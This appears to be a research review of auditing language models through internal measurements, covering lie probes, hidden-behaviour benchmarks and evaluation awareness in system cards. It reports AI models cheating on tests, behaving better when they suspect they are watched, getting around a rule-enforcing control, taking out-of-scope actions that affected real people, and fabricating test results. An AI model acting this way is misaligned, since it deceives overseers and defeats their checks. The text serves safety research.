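Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results from probes on seven of the same organisms and their own Bird Labs model. They trained their probes on 152,980 transcripts covering many kinds of falsehood. Their most complex probe had an AUROC of at least 0.90 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two that hide a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that underperforms at mathematics. Better training data may therefore fix much of what went wrong in *Did you lie?*. The samples differ, though, because Hollinsworth and colleagues also excluded lies that a monitor could not recognise from the written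 reasoning.

In their results, the simpler method had a slightly higher median AUROC than the probe across the eight models (0.913 against 0.908), although the probe had a small lead on the Bird Labs model. The simpler method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to admitting and denying a lie. An auditor who can obtain these probabilities may not need access to the hidden layers for this task.

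Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes on falsehoods that no safety researcher had planted. Language models developed in China often repeat the government's position on politically sensitive questions, and the probes separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. However, the labels came from a different company's language model, which judged the text of each answer, so an auditor who had that judge would not need a probe. The result matters for cases where every available judge would miss the same falsehoods.

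### Searching for an unknown fault

In all these tests, the auditor knew what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder job of finding a hidden behaviour without knowing what it is. It used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. The models learned the behaviour from either example conversations or documents describing it, then had weaker or stronger training to stop them admitting to it. There was one model for each combination of behaviour, teaching method and strength of concealment training.

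The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model run as an agent, which means it could act on its own over many steps. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any described the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
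| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a chat, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Completing replies already begun, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. The five white-box tools helped on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, raising the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same concealment training. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. On the hardest models, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

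White-box tools helped the agent find one behaviour, a scepticism about AI regulation that some models expressed only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. In the version that had learned the behaviour from documents and had weaker concealment, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs by chatting. A sparse autoencoder raised that to 8, because its features related to AI governance and criticism of government prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. An activation oracle raised it to 14. Two of the black-box tools reached 15, so inspecting the activations helped but wasn't necessary.

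The black-box tools had a clearer advantage with another behaviour. Some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped the agent find this. When the agent had the model write the user's side of conversations, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. With this method, the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the model.

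The comparison between black-box and white-box tools was slightly uneven. For the best black-box tools, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts, following hints from the agent. The autoencoder and oracle read activations from 50 general prompts that the researchers had fixed in advance. A preference that appears only when the user comes from Anthropic may leave little trace in the activations for a prompt that never mentions the company. The helper model made a large difference, since without it the same three black-box techniques found 34.5% to 35.0% of behaviours, slightly fewer than chat. An autoencoder that read activations on prompts chosen by a helper might also do better, but the benchmark did not include one.

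### Why good evidence does not always help the investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked, without an agent, whether the tools' outputs contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this check but did not help the agent. The researchers call this difference the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

Agents often failed to use a tool or used it badly. In two thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never tried it. When agents could write the opening words of the model's reply, they often chose words the model would probably have produced anyway, which revealed nothing.

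A tool could also mislead the agent. Agents that read the summaries of test conversations asked the suspect model about a third as many questions as agents with no tool. Half of them spent those questions on ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, and missed behaviours that ordinary chat would have exposed. Steering towards honesty did more harm, because the steered models often reported faults they did not have. It lowered accuracy on the easiest models by 11 percentage points.

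Finally, an agent could have the right evidence and not see what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the specific test cases. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output format of competition problems, which is close to the answer, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Agents also misread black-box evidence. The conversation summaries for one model plainly described enthusiasm that rose as the chat went on, but agents took it for flattery.

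The gap is therefore not specific to internal measurements, and it may narrow as agents improve. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model by late-2026 standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect a tool's packaging to matter less for more capable agents. Better reasoning alone would not remove false leads such as the invented confessions, but it might help an agent reject them.

### When asking the model works just as well

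A white-box tool can also appear to add information that the auditor could have obtained by asking the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. Each case listed ten facts, and the rule depended on one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation based on other facts, and the rest were not trained to explain themselves.

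The auditor, again a language model, saw ten cases with the model's decisions and at most one further source of evidence. It wrote down the rule it inferred, and a second language model applied that rule to 90 new cases. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can add:

0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √( ½ I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

Acc is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the evidence in brackets. D is the set of observed decisions, V the model's explanation, W the tool's reading and Y the decision on a new case X. The term I, the mutual information introduced earlier, measures how much information the reading adds about the decision beyond everything else the auditor has. If a truthful explanation already reveals the rule, I is zero and even a perfect tool cannot improve accuracy.

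| Evidence added to the ten decisions | Models with no training in explaining | Models that explain truthfully | Models that explain falsely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

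When the model's explanations of its decisions were truthful, asking the model was the most effective method. When they were not, only methods that trace a decision back to the input helped. The best of these, relevance patching, estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the decision. The autoencoder, circuit tracing and the other white-box tools did not reliably do better than examining the ten decisions alone.

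Zhong and colleagues examined what each tool's scores reflected. For relevance patching, whether a fact belonged to the rule explained about 56% of the variation in scores. For the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into word predictions, rule membership added only 2%, while 47% depended on which fact was being scored. The logit lens mostly detected that the input mentioned a fact such as horsepower, and gave little sign of whether that fact affected the decision.

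As in the study of lies, access to a model's internals could partly make up for having less data. With three observed decisions instead of ten, relevance patching led by about 10 percentage points when the model's explanation was missing or false, and the lead shrank as the number of decisions grew. An automated research agent spent about 25 hours on 78 attempts to improve the method and gained only one or two points. The study used small models with simple rules, which should make the auditor's job easier than it would be in practice.

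### Behaviour that nobody planted

Researchers planted all the hidden behaviours in *AuditBench* and *Pando*. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead looked for odd behaviour that models already showed in conversations with real users. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 replies. When an investigating agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the error appeared in 1 of 30 replies, so the names had caused the error.

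The researchers collected thousands of such edits, only some of which changed the behaviour. They showed a predictor (Claude Opus 4.8) the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would make a difference. Sometimes the predictor could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions. On 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma, they changed AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the settings, and no change was distinguishable from zero. Results were similar for a second model under study and for predictors from two other companies.

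The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but rarely connected the two. Among edits that did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output described one as causing the other in only 0.6% of cases.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted faults are easier because narrow training often leaves an anomaly in the activations, such as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, and the auditor only has to notice it. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, which anyone reading the conversation can already see. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* describes a test that fits this account, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motivation that made it put chocolate into every recipe and ask for tips. Agents with the autoencoder's descriptions did better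 than agents without them. A motivation that affects dozens of unrelated topics probably leaves the kind of anomaly that such a tool can show.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge an important limit of the study of natural behaviour. An auditor who wanted to know the effect of an edit could simply make the edit and observe the result. Internal measurements matter most when no such experiment is possible, for example when an auditor suspects that a model recognised a test but did not disclose this in its output. Failure on the easier problem is discouraging, but it does not establish that internal measurements would fail on the harder one.

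Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined the case in which descriptions of Claude's activations led auditors to faulty training data behind its Russian replies. They gave two older Claude models a description of the behaviour and asked for likely causes. One model included the right cause in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and the other did so in six of ten. The auditors might therefore have thought of the cause without looking inside the model, although the people who wrote the description already knew the answer and may have made it easier to guess. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that choosing between explanations deserves more attention than producing them.

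Sheshadri and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that producing the right hypothesis was the hard part. The two findings are compatible because the auditors started with different information. Someone who has seen Claude answer an English question in Russian already knows what needs explaining, whereas the *AuditBench* agents first had to find the odd behaviour.

### How the planting affects the result

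If planted faults leave unusual traces, a benchmark's results for white-box tools may depend on how its makers planted the faults. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tests this by giving models the same behaviours through different training methods and measuring how easily white-box tools can detect them. The training method had a large effect on detection, but no method made it consistently easier or harder across behaviours, tools and models. The one partial exception was what the paper calls integrated training, which often made the behaviours harder to detect.

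The effect of white-box tools also depends on the planted behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports audits of models with planted biases in a medical setting. All three white-box tools helped the auditor find biases about race, but steering lowered the recovery score for biases about age by 0.21. Audits without white-box tools succeeded more often when the model stated its bias more often (a correlation of 0.79).

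An auditing game with human teams, sometimes cited as evidence for greater access, is weak evidence for internal measurements in particular. Goyal and colleagues describe how a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Only four teams took part, and the successful ones could search the training data as well as the activations.

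### Judging a reply and looking for a fault

The good results for lie detection and the poor ones for *AuditBench* come from different tasks. A lie detector classifies a single reply as a lie or not, and its makers can use labelled lies to decide which activations matter. An auditor searching for an unknown fault has no labels and in effect tests thousands of features at once. A false-positive rate that would be excellent for judging a single reply can therefore make a search impractical. If a tool reads 10,000 features and wrongly marks 1% of them as suspicious, the auditor has about 100 false leads and perhaps one real one.

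In the lie tests, the auditor also had to judge a finished conversation, so extra evidence about the same reply was valuable. The *AuditBench* agent could keep asking questions until the model showed the behaviour openly, and after that the activations had little to add. The advantage of asking more questions disappears if the behaviour needs a trigger that the auditor would never think to try, or if the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

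Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp regard searching without labels or candidates as the hardest case for activation oracles and the most important one for auditors. They suggest ranking an oracle's answers by confidence and checking the top ones by hand. On every oracle they tested, the better rankings had an AUROC above 0.66, meaning that a correct answer ranked above a wrong one about two times in three. Ranking can shorten the list of leads, but the auditor still has to test each one, usually by asking the model new questions, as the agents did when the autoencoder pointed them towards AI policy.

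## How do developers use internal measurements to check their behavioural tests?

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports how often Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, cheated on a task designed to tempt it. The model took a shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took a shortcut in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

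An auditor who tests a model like Fable 5.2 may therefore score it better than its behaviour in real use deserves. Even the 34% could be too low, because the model may have guessed in some attempts that it was being tested. Across all of peralice's traps, Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of attempts, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the model with the next lowest rate. But it also exploited an unintended flaw in an ordinary programming test, and peralice's impression is that it lies and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative. The comparison with the added line covers only one task.

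Models can also identify a test without being given a hint. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests finding obscure facts on the web, and decrypted its answers. Evaluation awareness can therefore distort scores for ability as well as conduct.

Developers rely on such scores when they judge whether a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, partly from the company's own alignment assessment, that its models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment (harmful tendencies that developers neither wanted nor noticed). It also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

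Developers have started using internal measurements to find out how often a model suspects it is being tested when the prompt doesn't say so. Adding a line about the test to the prompt only shows how the model behaves once it has been told.

### Why counting remarks about testing is not enough

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to search a model's replies and written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but Anthropic's figures suggest that this misses most cases. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports that the model speculated in writing about how to satisfy a grader, against the intent of the task, in about 0.1% of training episodes. Descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned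 grading.

Those two figures measure different things, because awareness of a grader can be harmless. In about 0.5% of episodes, the internals suggested that the model was adapting its behaviour to please a grader. That figure is fairer to compare with the written rate, and it is still five times as high. Anthropic sampled only some of the tokens in each episode, so the true rates could be higher. But the 0.5% includes cases that Anthropic considers benign, and it varied with the wording of the instructions used to find the episodes.

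In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared internal and stated awareness of being evaluated in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a probe from 16 pairs of short prompts, one telling the model it was talking to a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They used the probe to separate real conversations from questions in MASK, a benchmark of honesty. At the best layer, the AUROC exceeded 0.7 for every model. However, when they ran each model three times on 1,000 MASK questions, at least 93.9% of each model's replies contained no sign of evaluation awareness, as graded by a language model.

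The probe also failed to predict which questions would prompt a remark about testing. The correlation between its score and the grader's never reached 0.19, and for four of the six models the best layer did no better than a random direction. However, this result is weaker than it looks because the remarks were so rare. Even in the model that made the most, only about 6% of replies contained any sign of test awareness, and with so few, a perfect probe could not have reached a correlation much above 0.4.

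The probe may also have detected differences in topic and style between MASK questions and ordinary conversations, rather than awareness of a test. Heidari and colleagues checked that random directions did not separate the two sets equally well, but a direction that represents a benchmark's style would also pass that check.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested how much models rely on style. They first asked 37 open models to classify 500 conversations as tests or real use. The best reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. They then used 5,733 prompts that varied format and purpose separately, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked like casual chat. The AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.508 for one version of Gemma 2 and from 0.644 to 0.491 for one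 version of Llama 3.1, because both models had mostly been recognising the format.

In another experiment, Nayan and colleagues reworded questions that ask a model to judge whether its developers are overseeing it, without changing their meaning. The Gemma model's accuracy fell from 0.575 to 0.338, which is worse than guessing. A probe fitted to its activations on the original questions still separated the reworded ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. A model may therefore hold the information needed to recognise a test even when it gives the wrong answer about one.

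The probe could have scored 0.98 even if the model did not know the right answer. The researchers fitted the probe with correct labels, and the rewrites preserved the content of the questions, so the probe could have learned to recognise subjects that appear more often in one group. Heidari and colleagues' test was harder in this respect because their probe had to work on texts quite unlike the 16 pairs used to build it. That probably explains much of the gap between 0.98 and their scores of just over 0.7.

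Across the 37 models, how well a probe could detect a test did not correlate significantly with how well the model itself could (correlation −0.11). An auditor who wants to know whether evaluation awareness has distorted a result needs to measure directly how that awareness affects behaviour.

### Suppressing awareness and repeating the audit

Anthropic has tried to find out how its models would behave if they did not suspect a test. The experiment has four steps:

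1. Find a direction in the activations that represents being in a test.
2. Steer against that direction while the model runs.
3. Repeat the behavioural audit, in which one language model puts the model under test through invented scenarios and another scores the transcripts for misconduct.
4. Repeat it again while steering against control directions, which have nothing to do with testing.

Heidari and colleagues steered with the same pairs of prompts that they had used for their probe. With v as the average difference between the "real user" and "AI evaluator" activations, they changed each activation h to

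h′ = h + α m v / |v|

where m is the average size of the model's activations and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards treating the conversation as real, and a negative one towards treating it as a test.

A negative α raised the average score for stated awareness by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, so the direction influences what models write about testing. A positive α did not consistently lower the score, because it was already close to zero. This makes it hard to tell whether suppression has worked in a model that rarely mentions tests. The strength also has to stay moderate, because one of the models returned empty replies at some settings.

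Anthropic (2026) ran the suppression experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. The main finding, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the resulting system card, was that suppression modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the business deploying the model. It had limited effects on other evaluations. Anthropic concluded that the model might be somewhat more willing to help with misuse once deployed than its tests suggested.

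According to the same review, steering reduced the model's remarks about testing but had much less effect on its unstated awareness. If so, the model in the repeated audit often still suspected a test but had stopped mentioning it. Removing that suspicion entirely could change the model's behaviour more than the experiment measured.

Anthropic's alternative explanation was that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, since a crude request for help with a crime looks suspicious whoever sends it. The model would then go through the same step when a real criminal sent the request, and would refuse. Suppressing that step in an audit would remove a defence that the model keeps in real use, so the original audit would have been accurate.

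According to the review, this should not be hard to test. One way would be to measure the same direction in real conversations where users attempt misuse. If the direction is as active there as in the invented scenarios, that supports the rival explanation, but if it is active only in the invented scenarios, the audit's scores are probably too good.

The rival explanation, that the model has lost a way of spotting criminals, predicts more cooperation with misuse, which is mostly what happened with Opus 4.6. It doesn't obviously predict that a model will deceive people on its own initiative. When Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Opus 4.8, it found moderate increases in cooperation with misuse, but also in unprompted deception, important omissions and reasoning that misrepresented how the model reached its answer. Anthropic interpreted this as a sign that evaluation awareness may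 modestly increase honesty and thoroughness. The results fit the idea that the model behaves better when it thinks it is being watched more than they fit the rival explanation.

In Opus 4.8, steering against one of the control directions reduced the model's remarks about testing roughly as much as steering against the real directions did. A drop in these remarks is therefore poor evidence that the steering specifically removed the model's awareness that it was being tested. It matters more whether steering against the control directions also increased deception and misuse, because if it did, the increases might come from general damage to the model's behaviour.

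Suppressing a model's recognition of a test can also improve its behaviour. Nayan and colleagues steered a version of Llama 3.1 at three layers at once and gave it 200 harmful requests. Pushing it towards "real use" lowered the requests' success rate by 7.5 percentage points, and pushing it towards "test" raised it by the same amount. Random directions of matching size had no such effect. This is the opposite of the pattern in the Claude models, so an auditor can't assume that a model will behave better when it recognises a test.

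Experiments that change the prompt support the same conclusion. Nayan and colleagues found that average compliance with harmful requests across 35 open models fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned a grader, but slightly further, to 12.2%, when it described the situation as real. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points. These effects nearly disappeared when the researchers scored the replies by keyword search instead of with a language model, with the number of significant effects falling from 21 to one in 140 comparisons.

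### What the newest system cards measure

Anthropic has since added a way to count unstated awareness without steering. An investigating agent reads each audit transcript using tools that describe the model's activations, and a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the descriptions connect awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 32% of transcripts reached this score for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 but with fewer restrictions.

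cheema makes two criticisms of the Mythos 5.2 card. It is unclear from Anthropic's wording how common evaluation awareness was, and the company gives almost no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either size or direction. The second seems the more serious. A figure of 43% would be alarming if the awareness was hiding misconduct, and much less so if it mostly led the model to write neater answers for a grader. A reader of the card can't tell which is closer to the truth, whereas the older suppression experiments at least attempted to measure the effect.

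Some of the cases behind such counts show that awareness of being tested can accompany either good or bad behaviour. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos 5.1, the investigating agent used a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into text. In some transcripts, this text suggested that the model believed it was being tested, although it never said so, and it behaved well. In others, the model appeared to believe that the setting was fake and that the testers were checking whether it would refuse a harmful request, but it complied anyway. A bad score on a test that the model believes is fake could make the model look more dangerous than it is in real use.

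The transcripts cannot show how common each pattern is, because Anthropic's behavioural monitoring had already flagged them as concerning and most came from an early version of the model. One of the milder examples is a simulated conversation, spanning many months, with a user who had become heavily dependent on the model. The model declined to make major decisions for the user and kept recommending friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned grading, but at several points the descriptions referred to the conversation as a scoring exercise. Much later, the model briefly considered in its written reasoning whether the scenario was a role-play or a test.

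A model that mistakenly believes a setting is simulated can also be dangerous, because tests sometimes reach real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

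Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 added scenarios for this danger, which measured how readily a model took harmful actions once it was convinced that its setting was simulated. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were significantly less likely to do so than Mythos 5. Anthropic still raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the assessment at "low".

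### Reading the internals during a bad act

Developers also use internal measurements to investigate why a model acted as it did when the behavioural evidence is already clear. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model internally represented some of its reckless actions as transgressive while carrying them out.

The same action can have different causes. In some of the Mythos 5.1 transcripts, Anthropic found that the model represented an action as against the rules, sometimes while getting around a control meant to enforce them, and then described it as routine. In others, the model did something consequential that the user had not asked for, but internally represented the user as having approved it. A behavioural audit would classify both as unauthorised actions. Clearer instructions might fix the second problem but are unlikely to fix the first, because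 the model already represented the action as against the rules when it took it.

In one coding session, Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and reported that one of its two versions won decisively in test runs, though it had run no tests. The autoencoder's description of the model's activations at that point included the phrase "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". This is evidence that the model fabricated the result rather than lost track of what it had done.

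However, anyone who read the transcript could have worked out without the description that the tests never happened, because the session had no tool for running code. The autoencoder could have produced the phrase by the same inference, from the text that the activations encode. Such tools also often invent details, so an auditor would need other evidence before treating the phrase as a record of the model's knowledge.

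It is also hard to show that an internal representation of wrongdoing affected the model's choice, because a model that processes a story about theft presumably represents theft too. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Claude Mythos Preview's model card, reports that Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to estimate which features had the most causal influence. The autoencoder's features had labels such as "avoiding suspicion", "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Gradients estimate how a small change to a feature would affect the output, so they are better evidence of influence than a feature's mere presence, though the labels can still be wrong.

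Anthropic concluded that the patterns in Mythos 5.1 matched what it had seen in earlier models, and that none indicated a significant misalignment concern. The match is only mildly reassuring, because those earlier models include Mythos 5.

### Does the Opus 4.8 assessment measure what it is meant to?

Critics of the Opus 4.8 card have questioned its construct validity, meaning whether its tests measure what they are supposed to measure. They argue that if suppressing evaluation awareness really made the model less honest, then some of its honesty in tests depended on being watched. If the drop in honesty came from disturbing the activations, then the experiment cannot detect the problem it was designed to find. In either case, the critics argue, readers should have less confidence in the behavioural scores.

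The first possibility should reduce confidence in the scores more than the second, because it is direct evidence that they are too good. The second means only that the experiment did not add the support Anthropic hoped it would. The critics say that none of their points shows Opus 4.8 to be unsafe, only that some of the card's conclusions are stated more confidently than the methods justify.

A separate objection is that some of the judges came from the same family as the model they judged. Claude Opus 4.7 screened its successor's training transcripts and scored how well the successor followed Anthropic's written principles, and a variant of Opus 4.7 was one of the investigators in the behavioural audit. Models from the same family, trained in similar ways, may overlook the same faults, which is the problem of shared errors from the worked example.

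Anthropic acknowledges in the card that scores from Opus 4.7 may inherit that model's biases. As a check, it tests whether its models give a transcript a better score when told that Claude wrote it. The effect is small. *Section 4b*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that it is below 0.2 points out of 10 for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and Anthropic found 0.1 points for Mythos 5.1. But this check detects only favouritism towards the name, so it would not reveal whether a judge consistently misses a certain kind of dishonesty.

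Adding internal measurements doesn't remove the audit's reliance on Claude's judgement. In the Mythos 5.1 work, a Claude-based investigator read the activation descriptions, and Claude also sorted its findings into patterns before people reviewed them. If that investigator misses the same problems as the judge in the behavioural audit, the two kinds of evidence could agree and both be wrong. Judge models from other companies, or people grading a random sample of transcripts, would be a better check than a second Claude model.

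### What other developers and outside evaluators report

Developers other than Anthropic have also reported evaluation awareness. Heidari and colleagues cite reports from Google in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026, but note that the companies use different measures, which makes comparison difficult. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, has compared several Anthropic system cards with ones from OpenAI and Google. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the comparison assessed how transparent and verifiable the documents are and did not test the models.

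Outside tests of the models themselves have been mostly behavioural. AISI found that Opus 4.8 could distinguish tests from real use with 79% accuracy when asked, up from 68% for Opus 4.7. The rate of unprompted remarks about testing rose from 21.7% to 26.3% in one of AISI's tests but fell from 3.4% to 1.2% in another. An auditor who used only the second test might have concluded that evaluation awareness was declining.

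Other outside work does not address this question. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 and studied whether the model would speed up AI research. METR says in its summary that this work does not assess the model's alignment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 is still low, but complains that such judgements ultimately rest on general impressions of the data.

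Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a verdict on Opus 4.6's alignment. Heidari and colleagues report that the model so often mentioned being tested that Apollo considered its own results unreliable.

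## What does it mean when a model's answers and its internals disagree?

Researchers compared language models' answers with their activations well before developers did so in system cards. By 2023, several groups had found that linear probes were slightly more accurate on factual questions than the models' own answers. Some likened this to deception, as though a model represented the truth internally but output something else. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) sorted the disagreements by type and found that few fitted that description.

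Liu and colleagues tested two models that are small by current standards, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions with two possible answers each. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions from web searches, SciQ contains science exam questions, and CREAK contains true and false statements about the world. For each question, they compared the answer the model gave the higher probability with the output of a linear probe on the model's final layer. They had trained the probe on separate questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

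| Type of disagreement | The model's answer | The probe's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confabulation | Confident and wrong | Unsure |
| "Deception" | Confident and wrong | Confident and right |
| Heterogeneity | More accurate on some questions | More accurate on others |

Suppose a model gives a false answer a probability of 95%. The case counts as confabulation if the probe gives the true answer 55%, which is barely better than chance, and as "deception" if the probe gives it 95%. Liu and colleagues use the word "deception" only to match earlier studies, and do not claim that such a model intends to mislead anyone.

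On BoolQ and SciQ, the model's answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and the two rarely disagreed with high confidence on both sides. Only CREAK produced a substantial number of deception-like cases, along with many probe errors. The models' answers on CREAK were also right only 50% to 51% of the time, no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues thought a better question format would probably change the mix of disagreements, especially on CREAK.

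Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration. A well-calibrated method is right about 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 70%. GPT-J's probes were well calibrated on all three sets, while its answers came close only on SciQ. The comparison also favoured the probes, because they had been trained on many examples of the task and the models had been given none. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe led by 1.7 on BoolQ.

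They also combined the two verdicts in a weighted average:

p(a | q) = λ × p_probe(a | q) + (1 − λ) × p_model(a | q)

Here q is the question, a is an answer and λ is the weight on the probe, which the researchers chose using 500 questions outside the final test. On SciQ, GPT-J's answers were right 84.1% of the time, the probe 88.6% and the combination 90.5%, so the combination made about a sixth fewer errors than the probe alone. It beat the probe in four of the six pairings of model and question set, but on BoolQ and CREAK it gained at most 0.3 points. If most disagreements had come from a model giving false answers despite better information in its internals, giving weight to its answers should not have helped.

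### When the output probabilities explain the disagreement

A model can also answer wrongly because it applies a bad cut-off to good information. Villuri and colleagues show this with the small model Qwen3-0.6B. They gave it 1,200 logic questions, each of which listed some premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. The invalid conclusions differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, such as an added "not". The model answered YES to every question, although a probe could pick out the valid conclusions when tested on logical structures that the researchers had not used to fit it.

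The probe could have succeeded partly by spotting implausible sentences, since a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.817 when the premises were removed from the prompt, compared with 0.962 when they were present. But some false conclusions used the same words as the true one with the roles swapped. For these, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The activations therefore held information about whether a conclusion followed from the premises, beyond how plausible it sounded.

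The model loses the information at the last step, when it turns its margin, m (the score for YES minus the score for NO), into an answer. The margin ranked the conclusions fairly well, but its average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, the cut-off between NO and YES. Every question's margin was above that cut-off, so the model answered YES every time.

The researchers then raised the cut-off from zero to τ, so an answer counted as YES only if m > τ. They set τ (about 2.93) using 29 of the 30 logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the cut-off at the median margin worked equally well and needed no labelled answers, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid.

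Villuri and colleagues use the margin to distinguish three situations in which a model's answers reveal nothing.

| Situation | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | What should help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Moving the cut-off |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Access to the internals |
| Absent | Low | Low | Neither |

By this test, Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated. The probe still outperformed the margin by 0.076, and only that gap suggests concealed information. The gap nearly disappears in larger models of the same family.

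| Measurement | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of the model's free answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead over the margin | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy after moving the cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

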